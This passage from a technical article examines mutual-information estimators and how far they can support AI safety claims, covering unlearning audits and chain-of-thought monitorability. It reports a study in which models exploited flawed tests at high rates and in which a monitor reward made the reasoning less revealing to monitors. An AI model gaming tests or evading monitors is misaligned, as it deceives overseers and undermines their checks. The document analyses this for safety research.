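Even this moderate change roughly halved the estimates from MINE. InfoBridge did much better, but its estimates depend on ε. With ε = 1, its last estimate fell from 84.24 to 61.63. On embeddings from a protein language model, the average error was 0.04 with ε = 1 and 0.775 with ε = 0.1. No single setting was best everywhere, and there is no obvious way to choose one without knowing the true value.

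The protein test is the closest of these to real neural activations. It used 20,641 pairs of 1,024-dimensional vectors, and the two vectors in each pair shared only a class label. KSG had an average error of 0.116 nats, MINE 0.223 and InfoNCE 0.237. MINDE-C was off by 9.29 nats and MINDE-J by 1,342. The vectors had been scaled to unit variance, and the test did not examine the effect of outliers.

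### The 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators in July 2026: KSG, MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE, MINDE-C, MINDE-J and WKL. WKL estimates three entropies separately from neighbour distances and combines them. In the simulated data, each of the two variables had one to three coordinates, and the true mutual information ranged from 0 to 10 nats. The table shows the average errors in nats for a true value of 5 nats and 10,000 samples. The log-gamma-exponential distribution has a heavy tail and a non-Gaussian copula.

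| Estimator | Gaussian | Student's t | Log-gamma-exponential | Rare event channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.84 |
| WKL | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 1.47 |
| MINE | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| NWJ | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 2.19 |
| InfoNCE | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 1.92 |
| MINDE-C | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| MINDE-J | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.95 |

No estimator has the smallest error in every column, which matches the paper's finding that none is best overall. InfoNCE does best on Student's t and ties with MINE on Gaussian data, while WKL does best on log-gamma-exponential data. MINDE-J has the largest error in the first three columns and the smallest in the last.

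Student's t looks much easier to estimate here than in the 2023 benchmark because the two tests measure different things. Foresti and colleagues reached 5 nats by making the underlying Gaussian variables strongly correlated. The shared scale adds only a small, fixed amount of mutual information, so an estimator can miss it entirely and still have a small error. These results do not show that newer estimators can detect information in the tails.

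The methods differ more when there are more coordinates and the true value is larger. With 64 Gaussian coordinates on each side, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, KSG gave 5 nats and MINE 9.5, while MINDE-C gave about 100. Transforming each coordinate to be uniform leaves the copula and the true value unchanged, but it lowered MINDE-C's estimate to 50. On log-gamma-exponential data, MINDE-C gave 72 nats and MINDE-J 288. Diffusion estimators can thus exceed the log N limit, but their estimates can be too high or too low.

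They also need large samples. With four Gaussian coordinates on each side and a true mutual information of 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. KSG gave 3.4, 5.2 and 6.6 nats, so it was less accurate than MINDE-C with 10,000 samples but much more accurate with 100 or 1,000.

Reducing the dimension of the data first can help even neural estimators. On pairs of raw MNIST images that shared only a digit label, NWJ had an error of 1.36 nats for a true value of 2.3. On 16-dimensional embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs, taken from a network trained on those photographs, NWJ's error for the same true value was 0.02 nats and KSG's was close to zero.

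### The rare event channel

The rare event channel is the test in this benchmark closest to a massive activation. With probability p, the channel fails, and both variables take the same fixed symbol. Otherwise both copy a random symbol Z. Foresti and colleagues then add independent noise within each symbol's interval, which makes the variables continuous without changing their mutual information. The true value is

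h(p) + (1 − p)H(Z),

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between failure and success. If failure is common, most samples are alike and a few have very high pointwise information.

Mutual information is the average of these pointwise values, and the average is hard to estimate if a few of them dominate. If Z is uniform over n symbols, their variance is

p(1 − p)(log n − log(1/p − 1))².

A shared massive activation is the case with n = 1, where success means only that the token is unusual. If 999 in 1,000 tokens are ordinary, the pointwise values have a standard deviation of 0.218 nats, about 28 times the true mutual information of 0.0079 nats. Even with exact pointwise values, an estimator would need about 76,000 independent samples for a typical error of 10%.

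In practice the variance often turns into bias. Suppose the channel fails 90% of the time and Z has 854 equally likely symbols, which gives a true value of about 1 nat. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,000 successes, barely more than one per symbol, so an estimator has little chance of learning the pattern. Foresti and colleagues saw such underestimates. When the true value was 10 nats, the errors ranged from 3.6 nats for MINDE-J to 6.9 for NWJ.

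The benchmark's rare events are only partly comparable to massive activations. They carry several nats of information, whereas the mere presence of a massive activation carries less than 0.01 nats, so missing this information entirely would matter little. The greater danger is that the outlier distorts the estimate for all the other tokens.

When the outliers form a separate group, another result from the same paper avoids this. If X and Y each reveal which group a sample belongs to, then

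I(X;Y) = H(group) + Σ πᵢ Iᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of samples in group i and Iᵢ is the mutual information within it. An analyst can therefore estimate the ordinary tokens and the first tokens separately. With one first token in 4,096, the entropy of the group is only 0.002 nats. The formula does not apply if the outlier appears in X but not in Y.

### Pretrained estimators

Most neural estimators train a new network for every dataset. MIST (mutual information via supervised training) instead trains one network in advance on many simulated datasets whose mutual information is known. The network takes a new dataset as input and predicts its mutual information directly, which makes estimation fast. The estimator by van den Berg and colleagues is also pretrained.

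The accuracy of such a network depends on its training examples. It could learn to ignore shared outliers if the simulations included many of them, but otherwise the method doesn't guarantee a sensible answer for a value 20,000 times the median. Pretraining also doesn't remove the log N limit. A network can predict a large value because similar simulated datasets had one, but this assumes that the new data resemble the simulated data.

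### Comparing the estimators

| Estimator | Main assumption | Response to outliers | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | The density is nearly constant around each point | Robust with single variables; one coordinate can dominate the distances between vectors | A few coordinates and a few nats; below about log N |
| MINE and NWJ | The critic can learn the pointwise information | A few shuffled pairs can dominate the exponential average | A few nats, preferably after reducing the data |
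| InfoNCE | As for MINE, with large enough batches | Stable, but rare pairs may be missed | Well below the log of the batch size |
| Flows with the Gaussian formula | The transformed vectors are jointly Gaussian | Gaps are hard to remove; non-Gaussian dependence is missed | Many coordinates and high information, if the dependence is nearly Gaussian |
| Learned copulas | The copula model is flexible enough | Separate distributions matter less; rare shared events need many samples | Depends on the model and the number of rare events |
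| MINDE | The network learns the scores accurately | Large values dominate training; small differences can disappear in the noise | Tens of nats with large samples; can overestimate greatly |
| InfoBridge | Average magnitudes are finite and ε suits the data | Fails on Cauchy data; asinh largely repairs this | Up to 80 nats in simulations with 100,000 samples |
| MIST and other pretrained networks | The new data resemble the training simulations | Unpredictable for outliers unlike those in training | The range covered by the simulations |

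## Which estimates can support a safety claim

A safety claim that information is present needs a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, the claim might be that a model's hidden state reveals whether its answer is false, or that its written reasoning reveals what it is about to do. An upper bound is needed to claim that information is absent, such as when a model is said to no longer hold someone's private data after its developer tried to remove them.

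A lower bound of 0.7 bits establishes that at least 0.7 bits are present, but a lower bound of 0.01 bits cannot establish that information is absent, because the true value could be 10 bits. Many published estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. The Gaussian formula can be too high or too low for vectors, and a synergy estimate, such as those behind the proposed synergistic core, subtracts several uncertain numbers from one another. The Effective-Information Consistency Score does not measure information about any safety-relevant label.

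### A lower bound from a classifier

Suppose Y is a label with a limited number of values, such as true or false, and Z is a hidden state. A researcher trains a classifier to read Z and assign a probability to each value of the label. The loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, and the average loss is the cross-entropy. It has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + D,

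where D is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. D is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), and therefore

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

A balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a classifier predicts the label from the hidden state with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on new examples, the hidden state carries at least 0.7 bits about the label, up to sampling error. This bound holds for any distribution of activations. Heavy tails can make the classifier harder to train, which lowers the bound, but they cannot push it above the true value. The log N limit is not a problem either, because the hidden state can carry at most 1 bit about the label.

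Sampling error can be large because the losses themselves can be heavy-tailed. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 10⁻³⁰ has a loss of about 100 bits on that example. If this happens once in 1,000 examples, it adds 0.1 bits to the average loss, and a test set that misses such examples makes the bound too high. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 caps each loss at 6.6 bits. With 10,000 independent test examples, an average loss of 0.3 bits then guarantees at least 0.62 bits of information with 95% confidence. The researcher must also choose the classifier and the layer without looking at the test examples, because picking the best of 40 layers on the same test set favours those that scored well by chance.

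Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound on mutual information, through Fano's inequality. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates this bound for a yes-or-no label with 1 bit of entropy. An accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires at least 0.531 bits, and 99% requires at least 0.919 bits.

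The bound applies to the label as the dataset defines it. If the false answers are longer than the true ones, a classifier can predict the label by detecting length, and the hidden state may carry no other information about falsehood. The bound also does not show that the network uses the information.

### Why a failed classifier does not show absence

A classifier can fail because it is too simple. If Y is the exclusive-or of two units, the units together determine Y, but a linear classifier does no better than chance and gives a lower bound of zero. Training can also fail, because plain gradient descent needs steps small enough for the largest coordinate. If one outlier feature is 100 times larger than the others, the classifier can learn from the others up to 10,000 times more slowly.

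Research on unlearning provides a real case. Retraining a large model without certain data is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods change the trained model to stop it from reproducing those data, called the forget set. One method, RMU, pushes the hidden states for the forget set away from their former values. Linear classifiers had recovered little hazardous knowledge from the resulting hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding probe. They attached a copy of the model's output layer to each earlier layer, trained each copy to produce the full answers on 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%.

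RMU had looked better than its rivals because models treated with it answered fewer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, 31.2% compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods. But under the new probes, RMU leaked substantially more than they did. The other methods also leaked. On a question from a set of news articles whose correct answer was 2005, a model treated with a method called NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 still produced 2005.

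These probes may have learned some answers from their own training examples, since several questions can concern the same person or event. Running the probes on a model retrained without the forget set would show how much this affects their results, but the main comparisons do not include such a model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the gap between outputs and hidden states. It concerns a direction in the hidden state R that hardly affects the output, and gives the information about a sensitive concept S as at least

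I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²).

Here μ is the average position along that direction for each value of S, N(μ) is its entropy power (a measure of spread based on differential entropy), and τ² is the variance of the fluctuations around μ. The theorem assumes Gaussian fluctuations, but the bound also holds for heavy-tailed ones because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance.

Two other features limit the theorem more. It requires the fluctuations to be independent of the text and the concept, but the text and the concept determine the fluctuations unless the network adds noise. If S has only a few possible values, so does μ, which makes N(μ) zero and the bound useless. The probing results do not depend on the theorem.

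### Where upper bounds come from

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a limited number of states sets an upper bound. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, however strange the activations behind it. The limit for 100 tokens is 1,661 bits. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, each stored in 16 bits, carries at most 65,536 bits, which is true but no help in showing that something is missing. (Noise of known variance also gives an upper bound, but ordinary language models add none to their hidden states.)

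The bound can support an absence claim only if it is small compared with the secret's entropy. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, so a single token could reveal all of it. If a system can only answer yes or no, each reply carries at most 1 bit, so someone would need at least 14 replies to be certain of the PIN.

A system can have serious leaks even when the upper bound on mutual information is tiny, because mutual information is an average. If a system reveals a user's whole four-digit PIN one time in 1,000 and otherwise reveals nothing, the mutual information is only 0.013 bits. A privacy claim may therefore also need a limit on the worst case.

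*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses the fact that text is discrete in an unlearning method. It defines mutual information for a model with a finite vocabulary and a fixed text length, and proves that this information limits how accurately anyone can detect whether the data to be forgotten contributed to the model. If the data is equally likely to have contributed or not, for instance, 0.01 bits would limit accuracy to about 56%. By the data processing inequality, a limit on the information in the hidden state would also apply to the output, but not the reverse.

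### An unlearning audit and its certificate

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, propose an audit that could support a claim that information is absent from a model. For each example, Y is whether it belongs to the forget set, B is the hidden state before unlearning, and U is the hidden state after. Residual knowledge is the information about Y that is redundant between B and U, and unlearned knowledge is the information about Y that is unique to B. They suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning".

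Residual knowledge is estimated with two logistic regressions on the final hidden layer, one for each model. Both predict Y, and a penalty pushes their predictions to agree. The estimate is H(Y) minus their average loss. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after simple gradient ascent and 0.08 bits after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits.

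Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is a lower bound, and argue that a lower bound suits an audit meant to find failures. They are right about high values. If the two regressions agree, 0.41 bits is good evidence that unlearning left something behind. But 0.08 bits is not evidence that RMU removed nearly everything. They concede elsewhere in the paper that they cannot certify unlearning.

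The audit uses the retrained model's near-zero score as validation, but that model's true residual knowledge is probably much higher. The text of an example determines whether it belongs to the forget set. If different texts produce different hidden states, the hidden states B and U determine it too, so each carries all of H(Y), which is 1 bit for balanced classes. The decomposition equations then force the redundancy to be 1 bit if no term is negative. This applies to every model, including one that has never seen the data. The audit therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can pick out the forget set, and even a score of zero would not limit what a better decoder could find.

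The score is still a useful warning sign. Its correlation with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten material ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model was trained on a given text. However, a low score can mislead. RMU had the lowest residual-knowledge score in all three families, but when Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU on TOFU with a smaller model, the unlearned model's leakage score over 64 sampled answers was 96.7, up from 84.3 before unlearning.

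Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains the model against the probes. It makes information harder to recover, but the results do not show erasure, although the paper also claims "genuine erasure" in its news example. On TOFU, the leakage score over 64 sampled answers was still 73.7, so much of the information was available from the output alone. After brief retraining on part of the news data, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the articles, compared with 41.3 for the strongest rival designed to resist such retraining. This is a 35% reduction, although the paper's text gives 61%.

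### Information in chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Some developers use a monitor, usually another language model, to read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. Anwar and colleagues study how much the reasoning can help. They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O, and the property of interest Y, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Reading the reasoning in addition to the prompt can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most

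√(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information in nats. So 0.02 nats would allow a gain of up to 20 percentage points.

Y is hard to label in advance, so they measure the information between the reasoning and the whole output instead. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The left side must be positive for the reasoning to help a monitor, but a positive value is not sufficient. For example, reasoning that only determines the names of a program's variables carries information about the output but none about whether the program cheats.

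The estimate uses a group of 16 responses to the same prompt. For each response, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the model gives to this output after its own reasoning.
2. Find the average probability of the same output after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning in the group.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio and divide by the length of the output.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the others. The average probability is about 0.097, and the logarithm of the ratio of 0.8 to that average is 2.1 nats. If the output is 20 tokens long, the score is about 0.11 nats per token.

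Estimates computed from text avoid the heavy-tail problem because the model supplies an explicit probability for every token, so the researcher needs no bins, noise level or density model for activations. However, before the division by length, the estimate cannot exceed log 16, or 2.8 nats. It is a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), which is an upper bound on I(Y;Z|X), so it does not limit I(Y;Z|X) from either side. So neither a high nor a low score shows whether the reasoning reveals misconduct. Rare misconduct also has little effect on an average. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, the information would fall by at most 0.011 bits even if the reasoning stopped revealing the harm.

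Anwar and colleagues then used the score as a reward during reinforcement learning. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with known loopholes: writing Python programs, solving mathematics problems, and translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. The hacking rate is the share of answers that pass the flawed test but fail the true one. The table shows the results at the end of training.

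| Task | Reward | Information score (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% |
| Python | Task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% |
| Mathematics | Task only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% |
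| Lean | Task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% |

Hacking fell substantially on every task, and repeating the Lean experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a similar result. This fall is the most important practical finding, and it does not depend on whether the score measures mutual information correctly. The reasoning also became more complete. On Python, a judge model's completeness rating rose from 0.8 to 2.6 out of 4, while legibility stayed near the maximum.

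There is much less evidence that the information score tracks how well a monitor can perform. On Python and Lean, adding the monitor reward slightly raised the final score, while monitor accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy is also a poor measure when nearly all answers are hacks or nearly all are honest. If both percentages cover the same answers, a monitor that called every Python program a hack would have been right 96% of the time in the first row, and one that called every mathematics answer honest would have been right 99% of the time in the sixth. Both would have been more accurate than the actual monitor, so its accuracy does not show that the reasoning helped.

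The negative scores in mathematics also need an explanation, because mutual information is never negative. Chance is an unlikely cause, since the score of −0.116 had a standard deviation of only 0.020 across three training runs. The probabilities used to generate the outputs may have differed from those used to score them, as the average of this formula can be negative only when the two differ.

### Five checks

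A researcher who estimates mutual information from activations can look for errors before relying on the number:

1. Leave out the first token, then the outlier features, and report the estimate each time.
2. Apply an invertible rescaling, such as asinh, to each coordinate. The estimate should stay the same.
3. Shuffle the pairs, so that each X goes with a random Y. The estimate should be close to zero.
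4. Vary the sample size and see whether the estimate settles.
5. Create synthetic pairs that have the activations' own marginal distributions and a known mutual information.

For two single coordinates, the fifth check starts with Gaussian pairs of known correlation and replaces each value with the activation at the same percentile. This keeps the mutual information the same, as long as no activations are repeated. For whole vectors, the analyst can adapt what Foresti and colleagues call the marginals-first approach, which pairs real data. The analyst divides the prompts into eight equal groups and pairs hidden states from different prompts in the same group. If the group can be identified from every hidden state, the true mutual information is exactly 3 bits.

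No single check is enough. The table applies the checks to the Gaussian formula in the earlier shared-outlier example, where the formula gives 3.11 nats instead of 0.008.

| Check | Gaussian formula (nats) | True value (nats) | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the outlying token | 0 | 0 | Yes, because the estimate collapses |
| Multiply X by 10 | 3.11 | 0.008 | No |
| Apply asinh to both variables | 0.004 | 0.008 | Yes, because the estimate changes |
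| Shuffle the pairs | about 0 | 0 | No |
| Collect ten times as much data | 3.11 | 0.008 | No |
| Synthetic pairs with an underlying correlation of 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.83 | Yes |

Shuffling doesn't reveal this error because it separates the two outliers, but it does reveal the formula's upward bias for large vectors. Only the fifth check can detect an estimator that always returns zero.

Leaving out coordinates is also safe for a claim that information is present. The data processing inequality implies that the remaining coordinates cannot carry more information than the full vector, so a lower bound on their information is also a lower bound for the full vector. Leaving out tokens changes the population, so the claim should cover only the tokens that remain.

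### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, turn the sample-size check into a full procedure for estimators that train a critic, such as InfoNCE:

1. Train the critic on most of the data and calculate the estimate on held-out data after each pass. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
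2. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates from the parts.
3. Give the critic more internal dimensions until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the average against γ and extend a straight line to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data.
5. Report that value with an error range, or report that the estimate is unreliable.

For example, if the averages are 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 bits for one, two and three parts, the line reaches 4.0 bits at zero. To test whether a straight line is suitable, the protocol fits the quadratic a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀ and calculates δ = |a₂/a₁|. If δ is above 0.1, it drops the largest value of γ and repeats the fit. If only values up to 5 remain, the estimate fails. A further check rejects fits where the line lies consistently above the data at large γ.

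On simulated data with 500 coordinates on each side and a true value of 4 bits, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and the diffusion estimator MINDE-C gave 131 bits even from 16,384 samples. The protocol was accurate because all the dependence came from 10 hidden variables. With 100 hidden variables, about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the 4 bits. Two layers of a language model can share thousands of dimensions, so the protocol would often have to report failure.

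It can also miss errors, particularly with heavy tails. On Student's t data with one degree of freedom and two coordinates on each side, it gave 0.27 ± 0.09 nats without a warning, although the true value is 0.43. With one coordinate on each side, it gave an accurate 0.21 nats but marked the result as unreliable. More data did not always help, as in the 4-bit example, where 16,384 samples gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits.

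The reported value comes from the training data, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues chose it because the held-out value was consistently too low in their tests, and they saw no significant overestimates. The held-out value is safer for a presence claim.

### Consistency tests

When the true value is unknown, a researcher can still check whether several estimates fit together. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed three such tests. They used an image as X and its top rows as Y:

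- **Independence:** the estimate should be zero if Y contains no rows, and should not fall as Y gains rows.
- **Data processing:** adding a second copy of the image to X, and a copy of Y with three fewer rows to Y, should leave the estimate unchanged, because the additions contain nothing new.
- **Additivity:** using two unrelated images and the top rows of both should double the estimate.

*MIST* (2025) applies the same tests to its pretrained estimator, after reducing the images to their principal components.

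The tests also apply to activations. Adding a copy of one coordinate, multiplied by 100, should not change the estimate, but it could greatly change one based on distances. Joining the hidden states of two unrelated prompts should double the information. If the original value were 5 nats, InfoNCE with a batch of 512 would fail this test because it cannot exceed 6.24 nats, and the doubled value would be 10. An estimator that always gave half the true value would pass all three tests, so estimators still need to be checked on synthetic data for which the true value is known.

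### The checks applied to residual knowledge

The audit by Goel and colleagues is a good candidate for these checks because a regulator or developer might act on a low score. The table shows which checks the paper's main text reports.

| Check | Reported? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first token and outlier features | No | Whether outlier features hinder the training of the classifiers |
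| Rescale each coordinate | No | Whether the score depends on training difficulties |
| Shuffle the labels | No, but the retrained model is a partial substitute | Whether the classifiers find information where there is none |
| Vary the number of examples | No, though the paper does compare model sizes | Whether a low score comes from too little data |
| Invent labels with known information | No | How much the classifiers miss |

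Massive activations are probably a minor problem here, since most models cancel them before the final layer. Sample size is a bigger concern. One standard version of TOFU has 400 examples in its forget set. Adding 400 others for comparison gives 800 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly. The score is therefore meaningful only on held-out examples.

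For the last check, the analyst could keep the real hidden states and define a new label by whether two coordinates have the same sign. The analyst would then flip 11% of the labels at random. If the two signs are independent and balanced, the hidden states carry 0.5 bits of information about this label. A logistic regression would probably recover almost none of it.

The published numbers can be checked for consistency. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y;B), the information in the model before unlearning. That model is the same for every unlearning method, so the sum should be too. But for Llama, the sum is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent, 0.74 with NPO and 0.89 with RMU, and the other two model families show a similar rise. The 0.26-bit difference between gradient ascent and RMU is more than three times the 0.08 bits of residual knowledge reported for RMU.
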